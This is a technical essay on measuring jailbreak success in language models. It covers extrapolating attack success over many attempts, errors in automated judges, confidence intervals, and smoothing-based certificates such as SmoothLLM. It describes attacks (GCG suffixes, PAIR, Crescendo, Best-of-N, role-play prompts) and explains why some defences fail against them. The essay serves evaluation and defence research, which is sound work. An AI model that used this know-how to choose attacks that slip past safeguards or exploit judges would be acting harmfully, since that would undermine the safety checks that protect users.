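The 1.66-point figure understates the likely error of a single evaluation. Feng and colleagues averaged the five predictions in each case before comparing them with the truth, so errors in opposite directions cancelled. The figure also covers only these 159 requests. If they are a random sample from a larger population and the true ASR@1000 is 84%, the choice of requests alone could add a standard error of up to 2.9 points.

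SABER also tends to underestimate success rates, which is the more dangerous kind of error. Its predictions were too low in nine of the 12 cases and too high in two. The largest error was a prediction of 82.5% where the true rate was 88.6%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency and leave its cause to later work. An evaluator who compared such predictions with a risk threshold would pass some models that should fail.

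The true ASR@1000 ranged from 72% to 100% across the 12 cases, so the experiment doesn't show how well SABER predicts whether a much more robust model's ASR@1000 stays below 10%.

### Rankings that change with the number of attempts

Which of two attacks succeeds more often can depend on N, the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to the text of a request did worse on a single attempt than a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, but it did better by N = 15. At N = 1,000, the true success rates were 92.6% for the random changes and 75.2% for the suffixes. The reversal is explained by SABER's fitted shape parameter a, which was 0.37 for the random changes and 0.16 for the suffixes. The suffixes worked well on some requests and almost never on others, so further attempts helped less.

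Models can change places too. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, criticise the common practice of judging one greedy answer, in which the model always picks the most probable next word. They tested four open-weight models on 100 HarmBench requests and counted harmful answers among many random ones. Under one attack that optimises the prompt, the results were:

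| Model | ASR@1 | ASR@50 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |

Gemma looks less safe when evaluators read 50 answers than when they read one. With the same amount of computation, attack success rates were up to 37 percentage points higher in evaluations that sampled many answers than in those that used a single greedy answer.

Some of this success does not depend on an optimised prompt. When Beyer and colleagues sent plain requests to Llama 3.1 8B, at least one of 50 answers was harmful for 46% of requests, and at least one of 1,000 answers was harmful for 65%. As with the unaltered image, evaluators need this baseline at the same N to tell how much an attack adds.

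Beyer and colleagues measure attack success for as many attempts as they could run, whereas SABER predicts it for larger numbers of attempts. Both depend on a judge, and more attempts create more chances for a false alarm, one of which is enough to count the request as broken. In Beyer and colleagues' data, many answers that complied without being useful had harm scores between 0.3 and 0.5, just below the cut-off.

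### Independent attempts

The formula for ASR@N assumes that attempts at a request are independent and equally likely to succeed. Whether this is reasonable depends on what counts as an attempt. Suppose half of all possible wordings of a request succeed 20% of the time and the other half never succeed. Ten attempts with a new random wording each time succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. If all ten attempts use the same randomly chosen wording, the probability is only 45%, because there is a 50% chance of choosing a wording that never succeeds.

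Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, therefore separates the number of prompt variants N from the number of answers per variant M. If p_{i,v} is the chance that one answer to variant v of request i is harmful, the success rate is

ASR@(N, M) = average over i of { 1 − [ average over v of (1 − p_{i,v})^M ]^N }

Feng and colleagues assume that every attempt draws a new prompt, a new answer and a new verdict, whereas Beyer and colleagues' ASR@50 counts 50 answers to one optimised prompt. The two papers' figures would therefore not be comparable even for the same model and number of answers.

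Attackers can also learn from earlier failures, and a provider can block an account or change its filters after repeated attempts. SABER's experiment could not detect such effects. It drew the 100 attempts for each prediction at random from the same 10,000 used to measure the true rate, so any change over time affected both equally.

### The shape of the distribution near zero

The Beta distribution is used for convenience and does not follow from how language models work. In a goodness-of-fit test by Feng and colleagues, nine of the 12 cases passed, one was marginal and two failed. With 159 requests, a pass is weak evidence that the distribution fits the hardest requests, which determine success at large N.

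Biroli argues that the curve isn't a true power law. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of a request's success probability approximately follows a bell curve, so extremely hard requests are rarer than under a Beta distribution, and the exponent grows slowly with N. If ASR@100 is 60% and the local exponent there is 0.4, as in the SABER example, Biroli's model gives an ASR of about 89% at N = 1,000 and nearly 99% at N = 10,000, compared with 84% and 94% from SABER. Such a difference would explain why SABER's predictions tend to be too low, although nobody has shown that it is the cause.

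Biroli tested the predictive model on five open-weight language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. It predicted success rates at 10,000 prompt variants from data on at most 100 variants, but each of those had 300 answers. The predictions therefore used up to 30,000 answers per request, three times the 10,000 attempts they covered. SABER uses far less data. Most of Biroli's experiments also added noise to the language model's internal representation of the prompt, which an outside attacker usually can't do.

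Both distributions imply that every request eventually succeeds. But if the model never gives a harmful answer to some requests, ASR@N levels off below 100%. Feng and colleagues describe an extension with a fixed share of unbreakable requests, but 100 attempts are too few to distinguish a success probability of zero from one of 0.0001. These probabilities lead to nearly the same success rate at N = 100 but very different rates at N = 100,000.

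### Bounds that need no assumed shape

If the attempts are independent, limits on ASR@N follow without any assumption about how requests differ:

ASR@n ≤ ASR@N ≤ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)^(N/n)

The lower limit applies if every request either succeeds within n attempts or never does, and the upper limit applies if all requests have the same success probability. If the probabilities differ, the requests that remain after repeated attempts are harder on average, which lowers the curve.

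For an ASR@100 of 60%, the limits at N = 1,000 are 60% and 99.99%, so SABER's 84% depends heavily on the assumed shape. For an ASR@100 of 2%, the limits are 2% and 18%, so the model could be above or below a 10% threshold at 1,000 attempts. Fitting a shape would hardly help, because only about three of 159 requests would have succeeded.

To guarantee an ASR@1000 of at most 10%, the true ASR@100 has to be at most 1.05%. Showing this at an error level of 5% takes at least 285 randomly drawn requests with 100 failed attempts each, or 28,500 attempts. Testing ASR@1000 directly takes at least 29 requests with 1,000 failed attempts each, or 29,000 attempts. Without an assumption about the shape, predicting from a smaller N therefore saves almost no attempts.

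## Seeds and automated judges in jailbreak success rates

An ASR@N calculation assumes that every verdict of success or failure is correct. For jailbreaks, these verdicts usually come from a fallible language model acting as judge, so a reported success rate depends on the judge and its settings as well as on the attack and its seed.

### Requiring ten harmful verdicts

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of the chip maker Qualcomm, ran four attacks on five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using five seeds per request. Best-of-N tries random variations of a request, PAIR and TAP have another language model rewrite it, and Crescendo leads up to it over several turns. The judges were two versions of Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe.

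They propose counting a jailbreak as successful only if the judge returns a harmful verdict k times out of k. If each verdict is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, this happens with probability p^k. ASR@N does the opposite, because one success in N attempts is enough. The two rules give very different results for ten tries:

| p | All 10 harmful | At least 1 of 10 harmful |
|---|---|---|
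| 99% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 10% | under 0.1% | 65% |

Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. PAIR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The attacks ranked in the same order at both values, with PAIR ahead of TAP and TAP ahead of Best-of-N. Some drop was inevitable because extra verdicts can only disqualify successes, so the informative result is the size of the drop.

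Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that rates based on one verdict are inflated. But one verdict per request gives an unbiased estimate of the average p, while ten unanimous verdicts estimate how many requests have a p close to 1. Neither measures how often an attacker who needs only one harmful answer would succeed. A prompt that works half the time is dangerous but almost never passes the unanimity rule. An evaluator testing a 10% limit could make an unsafe model pass by raising k.

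The rule is more useful for checking the judge, and the results suggest it did that here. When the judge had no randomness, the success rate was the same at k = 1 and k = 10 in every combination. If the attacked model had written a new answer for each verdict, some of those answers would probably have been refusals and the rate would have fallen. The fall of 12 to 24 points therefore seems to measure how often the judge gives different verdicts on the same answer, rather than how often the same prompt would work again.

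As a check on the judge, requiring unanimity removes most random false alarms but makes misses much more common. A judge that flags a harmful answer 95% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time. A majority vote would reduce both kinds of random error.

### Judge temperature and seed spread

Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. At temperature 0, the model picks the most probable word each time, and at 1 it samples from its full probability distribution. With k = 10, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 lowered Crescendo's success rate from 86% to 32%.

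Monteuuis and colleagues describe this effect in two incompatible ways. They call it an inflation of the single-verdict rate by up to 54 points in their introduction, but report a fall of 15 to 54 points in their results section. The unanimity rule should produce a fall. If a judge at temperature 1 calls an answer harmful 90% of the time, it always calls that answer harmful at temperature 0, but gives ten harmful verdicts in a row at temperature 1 only 35% of the time.

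Using a single verdict could raise or lower the success rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with true-or-false questions. If a model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between one third and 1, its average score is 67%. Setting the temperature to 0 rounds each chance to 0 or 1, which raises the average to 75%. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. If the answer is a single word, evaluators can read its probability from the model instead of sampling. This would also work for a judge that answers "safe" or "unsafe".

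Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee repeatable answers from a commercial service. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at that setting. The answers were identical 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

Changing the attack's seed moved the success rate by up to 20 points in most combinations, and by 50 points for Best-of-N with the larger judge at k = 10. These spreads are far larger than the hundredth of a point for AutoAttack on an image classifier, but Monteuuis and colleagues attribute part of the largest one to having tested only 10 requests. With so few requests, one changed outcome moves the rate by 10 points. If each request succeeds with probability 0.9, the highest and lowest rates among five seeds will differ by about 20 points on average, and by nearly 40 if the probability is 0.5. Most of the reported spread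 could therefore come from the small number of requests.

The paper's appendix instead describes 1,000 prompts with five seeds each, or 5,000 runs. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, because the requests come from JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful requests. The individual rates quoted above, 96%, 80%, 86% and 32%, are all multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 runs (10 requests with five seeds each).

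Measuring a jailbreak success rate over more runs gives a more precise estimate. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for a rate of 86% would be 74% to 93% with 50 runs and 85% to 87% with 5,000. Runs on the same request aren't independent, so the correct interval is wider in both cases.

### False alarms among 100 answers

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak and collected 100 answers to each. They used three automated judges:

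- **Keyword matching** counts an answer as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. By this measure, 100% of requests succeeded at least once.
- **A trained classifier** gives each answer a risk score. It put the success rate at 80%.
- **Qwen3-30B**, a language model following written criteria, checks whether the answer refuses and how specific and convincing it is. It put the rate at 50%.

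All three judges reported a 0% success rate with one answer per request, and disagreed only when each request had many answers. Some of the answers that passed were incoherent text containing words from the request. One of the researchers read the answers and estimated the success rate at roughly 42%, but describes this estimate as informal and subjective. The experiment was run only once, and nobody had validated Qwen3-30B for this task.

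Suppose that a model never gives a harmful answer and that the judge wrongly flags each answer with probability f. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among N answers is 1 − (1 − f)^N. This is the success rate the evaluators would report for a perfectly safe model:

| f | 1 answer | 10 answers | 100 answers | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
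| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3.9% | 3.9% | 33% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The last row uses a measured error rate. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels. The most accurate, JADES, splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. It wrongly marked 5.8% of the unsuccessful answers as successful in one dataset and 3.9% in the other.

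The second dataset contains no plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the judge's error rate should be lower on a model that mostly refuses. If 95% of a safe model's answers are refusals that the judge never flags, and the judge flags 3.9% of the rest, f is about 0.2%. With 100 answers per request, the model would still appear to fail on 18% of requests.

For a perfectly safe model to score below 10% at N = 100, f can be at most about 0.1%. To show that a judge is this accurate with 95% confidence, evaluators would need about 3,000 harmless answers, all judged correctly. The 3.9% comes from only 257 unsuccessful answers.

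In practice, a judge's errors aren't independent. A judge may misread every answer in a certain style, which can concentrate false alarms on a few requests and make the totals lower than in the table. An attack can also exploit those errors. In one of Monteuuis and colleagues' experiments, the attack kept searching until its own judge had returned ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one. This raised the success rate at k = 10 by 12 to 30 percentage points. Best-of-N could try up to 10,000 candidates, enough to find answers that this judge consistently flags as harmful, whether or not they are.

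Human labels suggest that judge error is a serious problem. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 answers that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. By their counts, people considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful, although the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers. On a balanced subset, four other judges did little better than chance. This result doesn't mean that judges guess at random on ordinary refusals, because the sample included only answers that one judge had already flagged.

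Schwinn and colleagues correct the success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it. The corrected rate can be too low when a request has several flagged answers. If each of ten flagged answers independently has a 22% chance of being harmful, there is a 92% chance that at least one is. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

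### When two success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare. The second, measurement validity, is that the requests and the judge measure those quantities accurately.

A published comparison on Llama 2 13B fails the first condition because it gave two attacks different numbers of attempts. Generation Exploitation scored 89%, taking the best of 392 answers per request (eight from each of 49 sampling settings). GCG, which optimises a suffix for the prompt, scored 31% with one answer per request. If each answer had a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts would succeed at least once 98% of the time, so the 58-point gap doesn't show which attack is better.

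Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether repeated sampling alone could match more elaborate attacks. They sent 160 unchanged requests to Llama 2 7B, drew 50 answers to each at a temperature of 2.0, and got a success rate of 83%, counting the best answer to each request. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on this model, also counting the best of about 50 tries. Its 31% baseline for unchanged requests used only one answer per request. The judges weren't identical, so the 5-point difference is only approximate, but most of the jailbreak's apparent advantage over the baseline came from the extra tries.

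Nguyen and colleagues found that changing how many answers each attack can generate can reverse the attacks' ranking. Against Vicuna 7B, an attack that rewrites the request scored 64% with up to 25 answers, while one that wraps it in a science-fiction story scored 32% with only one. When both had at most five answers, the story attack scored 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. The lower limit also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

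The second condition can fail because a helpful answer to some requests isn't a safety failure. For example, the same 160 requests include "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?" Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one that would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if fulfilled.

It can also fail because of the judge. Let r be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it flags. With one answer per request, the expected reported rate is

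TPR · r + FPR · (1 − r)

Suppose two models both have a true jailbreak success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. On the first model, it counts 76% of the successful jailbreaks and 16% of the failed ones as successes, so the reported rate is 46%. On the second, it counts 90% and 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. The reported rates differ by 14 points despite the judge's equal accuracy because it misses more successes on the first model and wrongly counts more failures as successes on the second.

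### A narrow interval around the wrong number

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) reports success rates of 16.8% for Llama 3 8B and 40.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, using 250 prompts for each model and a judge based on refusal phrases. The 95% intervals are about 13% to 22% and 35% to 47%, so the difference looks far too large to be chance.

Most of the original gap came from apostrophes, not from chance or a difference in safety. The judge's list of refusal phrases, such as "I can't", used only straight apostrophes, and Llama 3.1 often wrote curly ones, so the judge could count a refusal as a success. At least 49 of the model's 102 supposed successes were refusals. A language model acting as judge put the two rates at 17.2% and 18.4%, but these may also be wrong because that judge hasn't been validated against human labels.

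A larger sample narrows the confidence interval but leaves the judge's bias unchanged. Suppose a model's true success rate is 15%, and the judge flags half of the harmful answers and 1% of the harmless ones. The expected reported rate is 8.35%. With 10,000 requests, the 95% interval is about 7.8% to 8.9%, so the model passes a 10% test with the whole interval below the threshold. A larger sample makes this false pass more likely. The error level ζ limits false passes only if the verdicts are correct.

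Automated judges can miss most harmful answers. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared a dedicated safety classifier with three general chat models as judges. The classifier found 97% of harmful answers, while the chat models found between 6% and 65%.

Running a judge repeatedly on the same response removes only its random errors. Adding more judges may not help much either, because they can make the same mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

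Evaluators who know the judge's error rates can undo the bias by solving the formula for r:

r = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, (8.35% − 1%) / (50% − 1%) recovers the true success rate of 15%. The judge's error rates have to be estimated from human labels on answers from the same model and attack, so they are uncertain too. If people had labelled 50 answers as harmful and the judge had caught 25 of them, the interval for TPR would be 37% to 63%. The corrected success rate would then lie between about 12% and 21%, before accounting for sampling error in the observed success rate and the false positive rate. This interval is much wider than the uncorrected 7.8% to 8.9%, but it correctly places the model above the threshold.

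### Why 1,000 prompts with five seeds are not 5,000 tests

Suppose the judge is perfect and evaluators run an attack on 1,000 randomly drawn requests, with five seeds each. The attack always succeeds on 60 requests, succeeds half the time on another 60, and never succeeds on the rest. It should succeed in about 450 of the 5,000 runs, or 9.0%.

Monteuuis and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which works better than the usual normal approximation when the sample is small or the rate is near 0% or 100%. With q for the observed rate, n for the number of independent tests and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

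( q + z²/2n ± z · √( q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

The formula in their appendix divides the part after the ± by 1 + z²/n twice instead of once. This hardly matters with 5,000 tests, but with 10 it would make the interval 28% too narrow.

Setting n to 5,000 gives an interval of 8.2% to 9.8%, which is entirely below a 10% threshold. But if a request succeeds with one seed, it will probably succeed with the others too, so the last four runs add little information about requests in general. As Miller points out, pooling repeated answers to the same question violates the assumption of independent draws. The evaluators should instead calculate the standard error from one average per request:

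1. Average the five results for each request.
2. Calculate the standard deviation of the 1,000 averages, here 0.264.
3. Divide it by √1,000, which gives a standard error of 0.84 percentage points.

The pooled calculation gives 0.40 points, less than half as much. To use the Wilson formula, the evaluators can convert the 5,000 runs into an equivalent number of independent tests. Health surveys that examine several people in each village do this with the design effect, which *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* gives as

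1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of runs per request, and ρ is the correlation between two runs on the same request. In the example, ρ is 0.82 and the design effect is 4.27, so the 5,000 runs give about as much information as 1,170 independent tests. The interval becomes 7.5% to 10.8%, and the evaluators can no longer conclude that the rate is below 10%.

Treating all runs as independent also raises the rate of false passes. With a similar pattern of results and a true rate of exactly 10%, a test that makes this assumption and has a nominal error level of 5% would pass the model about 21% of the time.

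Running more seeds per request reduces the standard error only slightly. With 1,000 requests, one seed per request gives a standard error of 0.90 points, five give 0.84, and an unlimited number would give 0.82. Attacking 5,000 different requests once each would take the same number of runs as five seeds on 1,000 requests, but would give a standard error of 0.40. Extra seeds are still useful for estimating how much the result depends on chance, or for measuring ASR@N.

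The right interval also depends on the claim. If the evaluators want the average success rate on exactly these 1,000 requests, the uncertainty comes only from the seeds, not from the choice of requests. The standard error is then 0.17 points, and the pooled interval is too wide.

Even the corrected calculation is unreliable with only a few requests. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, puts the usual minimum at about 50 groups (here, 50 requests). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with at most 100 questions and found that intervals based on the normal approximation were too narrow, even after correcting for groups. The method that worked was a Bayesian model that gives each group its own success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution as in SABER.

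These calculations assume that each request gets its own random choices. Some attacks instead optimise one suffix and add it to every request, so an unlucky seed lowers the success rate on all of them. In that case, evaluators have to repeat the whole attack with new seeds and report how much the overall rate varies. Nguyen and colleagues make the same point about their 100 answers per request, which came from one run of the experiment and so can't show how much a second run would differ.

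## Sampling-based certificates for language models

A jailbreak success rate describes only the attacks that the evaluators ran. To get guarantees that cover other attacks, several research groups have adapted randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of an input. Gaussian noise can't be added directly to text, so these methods replace, mask or delete characters or tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads. Some of the guarantees cover every small change to a prompt, while others hold only for attacks whose behaviour researchers have already measured.

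### How SmoothLLM works

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, designed a defence against adversarial suffixes, the strings of odd characters that attacks such as GCG append to a harmful request. They had noticed that these suffixes often stop working when a few characters change. The defence has four steps:

1. Make n copies of the prompt and, in each, replace a random share of the characters with random ones.
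2. Let the model answer every copy.
3. Use an automated judge to mark each answer as a jailbreak or not.
4. If more than half of the answers are jailbreaks, return one of those. Otherwise, including after a tie, return one of the others.

Of two variants, one inserts characters and the other overwrites a continuous patch of text. Without the defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests against Vicuna and about half against Llama 2. When the defence used more than six copies and replaced enough characters, GCG's success rate fell below 1% on both models. On Vicuna and GPT-4, the defence only halved the success rate of PAIR, which rewrites the request in fluent language.

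This protection has drawbacks for ordinary users. The model must generate n answers for every prompt, and the altered characters make harmless questions harder to answer. With 5% of characters altered and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

### A guarantee for attacks that always break

The original guarantee assumes that a suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the jailbreak fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters have changed. Robey and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption. The assumption reduces the problem to counting how many altered characters fall inside the suffix.

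Take a prompt of m = 240 characters, of which the last m_S = 100 are the suffix, and suppose that the jailbreak fails once k = 6 of those have changed. The defence alters 10% of the prompt, or M = 24 characters, and on average 10 of them are in the suffix. The chance u that one copy has at least six altered suffix characters, and is therefore harmless, is

u = Σ C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M), summed over i from k to M

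This gives about 98%, ignoring the small chance that a random replacement matches the original character. The defence succeeds if at least half of the copies are harmless, which has probability

Σ C(n, t) · u^t · (1 − u)^(n−t), summed over t from n/2 (rounded up) to n

With ten copies, the vote would go wrong less than once in 20 million tries.

### A guarantee for attacks that sometimes survive

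Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B and found that success rates fall gradually as more characters change, without reaching zero. In their replacement, a jailbreak may still succeed with probability at most s after k or more suffix characters have changed. (They write ε for s, but ε already stands for the perturbation budget.)

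The chance that one copy is harmless is then at least (1 − s) times the earlier value. With s = 5% in the same example, u is at least 93%, and a ten-copy vote fails at most about once in 48,000 tries. An attacker who submitted the prompt 1,000 times would have about a 2% chance of getting through. Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest ten copies to meet the example's target of a 95% chance of stopping one attempt, but by their formula two are enough, because a tie counts as safe.

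The values of k and s come from curves fitted to measured attacks. For GCG on Llama 2, the success rate after k changed characters was approximately

- 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013 for scattered replacements, and
- 0.165 · e^(−0.112k) + 0.043 for a continuous patch.

| Suffix characters changed | Scattered | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 17% |
| 6 | 4% | 13% |
| 10 | 2% | 10% |
| 20 | 1% | 6% |

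The scattered curve first drops below 5% at k = 6, which is where the example gets its numbers. The patch curve doesn't drop below 5% until 28 characters are changed, more than the 24 that the defence alters, so patches give no guarantee at s = 5%. The fits are also rough, because with no characters changed both curves describe the same unaltered attacks, yet they give 31% and 21%.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra also plotted curves for PAIR on both models. PAIR's success rate generally falls more slowly than GCG's and levels off higher, which they attribute to PAIR relying on the prompt's meaning rather than on an exact string.

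### Where the measured guarantee breaks

The formula is valid only if s holds for each suffix, but the fitted curves average over many suffixes. Suppose that 5% of suffixes survive every alteration and the rest survive none. The average survival rate is 5%, as in the example, but the vote is always wrong for the suffixes that survive, so the defence fails on 5% of attacks instead of 0.002%. Using average success rates in the formula for restarts gave wrong answers for the same reason.

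A new attack can also have a much higher s than the attacks used for the fit. With ten copies and the other numbers unchanged, the guaranteed chance of stopping one attempt depends on s as follows:

| Survival probability s | Guaranteed chance of stopping the attack |
|---|---|
| 5% | 99.998% |
| 30% | 94% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 0.1% |

Voting amplifies whichever outcome is more common, so extra copies make the defence worse against an attack that usually survives. The mathematics is still correct in the last row, but an operator who had measured only GCG would keep quoting the first row. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that the fits apply to one combination of model and attack and that users must repeat them for their own threats. Even repeated measurements don't cover attacks invented later.

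### Certificates for every small substitution

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, avoid assumptions about the attack. They certify a safety detector, which is a language model that decides whether a prompt is harmful. They do not certify the answers of the model it protects. They make many copies of the prompt, mask each token in each copy with probability β, and have another model try to fill the gaps before the detector reads the copies.

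Suppose that the detector flags a share p of the copies of a harmful prompt, and an attacker then substitutes d tokens. In a share β^d of the copies, the masks hide all d of those positions, so the original and the altered prompt look identical and the detector treats them alike. At worst, the attacker changes the verdict on every other copy. The flagged share for the altered prompt is therefore at least

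p − (1 − β^d)

This holds for every choice of d substitutions, whichever method found them. It doesn't cover inserted or deleted tokens, so the distance is narrower than the usual edit distance. *RS-Del* (2023) certifies classifiers of computer files against insertions, deletions and substitutions together, and *AdaptDel* (2025) also certifies text classifiers by edit distance.

The bound shrinks quickly. With β = 0.1, four substitutions can reduce the flagged share from 100% to 0.01%. The certificate is useful only if the detector still counts such a prompt as harmful, so Chen and colleagues set the detector threshold τ at 0.000046, or about one flagged copy in 22,000. The certified radius is the largest number of substitutions for which the bound stays at or above τ. Averaged over 50 harmful prompts and three detectors, it depends heavily on that choice:

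| Detector threshold τ | Mean certified radius, in tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.000046 | 1.64 |
| 0.0001 | 1.39 |
| 0.001 | 1.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 or 0.5 | 0 |

At an ordinary majority threshold of 0.5, the certificate guarantees nothing.

The number of copies matters because the evaluators estimate p with a Clopper–Pearson lower bound. If the detector flags all of 10,000 copies, the bound at 99% confidence is 99.954%, which is enough to certify three substitutions. With 100,000 copies it is 99.995%, just enough for four. A million copies can't certify five, because five substitutions could push the flagged share below τ even if p were exactly 1. The mean radius was 1.39 with 10,000 copies and 1.64 with either 100,000 or a million.

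Such a low threshold is hard to use in practice. If the detector flags one copy in 22,000, it takes about 100,000 copies to have a 99% chance of seeing at least one flagged. A low threshold also risks false alarms. Chen and colleagues chose τ after the detector had flagged none of 100,000 copies of harmless test prompts, but had no separate prompts on which to check the false alarm rate.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, also hide random tokens, but they train the model to cope with the gaps. They report that this cut the success rate of GCG-style attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless prompts. However, the paper's printed condition for certification is too weak. It requires the gap between the two labels' vote shares to exceed 1 − 2P, where P is the chance that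 a sample contains no altered token, but a majority is safe only if the gap exceeds 2 − 2P. If P is 50% and the winning label gets 60% of the votes on the original prompt, the printed condition certifies the result, although an attacker could reduce that share to 10%.

### What a unanimous vote proves

SmoothLLM uses only a handful of copies, which is too few for much statistical certainty. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, calculated how many votes it takes to show that most random alterations of a prompt lead to a safe answer. If all n votes are safe, the lower end of the two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is

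0.025^(1/n)

When all the votes agree, the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for that answer's probability is 47.8% with five votes and 54.1% with six, so a unanimous vote certifies a majority only if there are at least six votes. Five fair coins all land heads about 3.1% of the time, which is more than the 2.5% that a two-sided test allows on each side, and six do so about 1.6% of the time. With ten votes, the evaluators can certify a majority despite one dissenting vote, but not two.

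Even a certified majority covers only random alterations of the one prompt the model received, not a prompt that an attacker has reworded. It also assumes that the judge marked the answers correctly.

### Jailbreaks that work through meaning

Pratap and colleagues tested attacks outside the certified changes. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from public sources, mostly fluent role-play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios, and ran them on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Such prompts have no fragile suffix, and a reader can still follow a story when a tenth of its letters are wrong.

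| Defence | Mean success rate | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.33% | 24% | 56% |
| SmoothLLM, 10 copies | 15.17% | 38% | 49% |
| Semantic Smoothing, 7 copies | 16.00% | 32% | 62.5% |

The other four models refused every prompt when undefended, so nearly all the information comes from these two. If the 600 conversations per defence are treated as independent, SmoothLLM's effect on the mean lies between a fall of about 2 points and a rise of about 6. The rise for Phi-4 has a p-value of about 0.03, but the audit included 30 such comparisons, and about one would look that extreme by chance.

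Semantic Smoothing paraphrases and summarizes each copy instead of changing characters. Its seven votes were enough to certify a unanimous result, so the small number of copies doesn't explain its failure. A faithful paraphrase preserves the harmful meaning of a request.

Erase-and-Check deletes tokens from the end of a prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains. Its guarantee covers harmful requests with a short added suffix, because one of the deletions recovers the original request. The public jailbreaks had no suffix to remove, and their success rate was 13.16% whether the defence erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt.

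Chen and colleagues found stronger evidence that smoothing can do harm. One attack fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. Vicuna refused 66% of these prompts without a defence, but only 16% after a defence had replaced random tokens and tried to restore the text. The test used 50 requests. It counted refusals by looking for set phrases, so some of the answers counted as successful attacks may have been confused answers.

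None of the prompts in the audit were tuned to defeat these defences, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

### Are partial guarantees worth having?

Defenders of these methods argue that a limited guarantee still makes attacks harder. Robey and colleagues point out that GCG makes about 256,000 queries to produce one suffix, while their defence needs at most about 20 per prompt. Kumarappan and Mehrotra argue that an operator can measure the attacks it expects, decide how much risk to accept and set the defence accordingly. Cheng and colleagues value a true certificate because it ends the cycle in which each new attack defeats the last defence, at least within the certified radius.

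These are good reasons to use such a defence as one layer among several. They don't show that jailbreaks in general succeed less than 10% of the time, because nobody knows what share of future attacks will be fragile suffixes or changes of one or two tokens. Researchers who build the certificates acknowledge the mismatch. *AdaptDel* describes edit distance as a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning, and Chen and colleagues say that counting changed tokens doesn't fully match how meaning works.

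Better proofs can't close this gap on short requests. For each of 50 harmful prompts, Chen and colleagues estimated the fewest tokens that would have to be removed to make the request harmless. The average was 3.12, so a detector that classified every prompt correctly could have a mean radius of at most 2.12. Their GPT-4o detector reached 2.02. A much larger radius would require flagging harmless prompts, and it still wouldn't cover a paraphrase that replaces ten words.

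## Safety thresholds in the EU AI Act and in developers' reports

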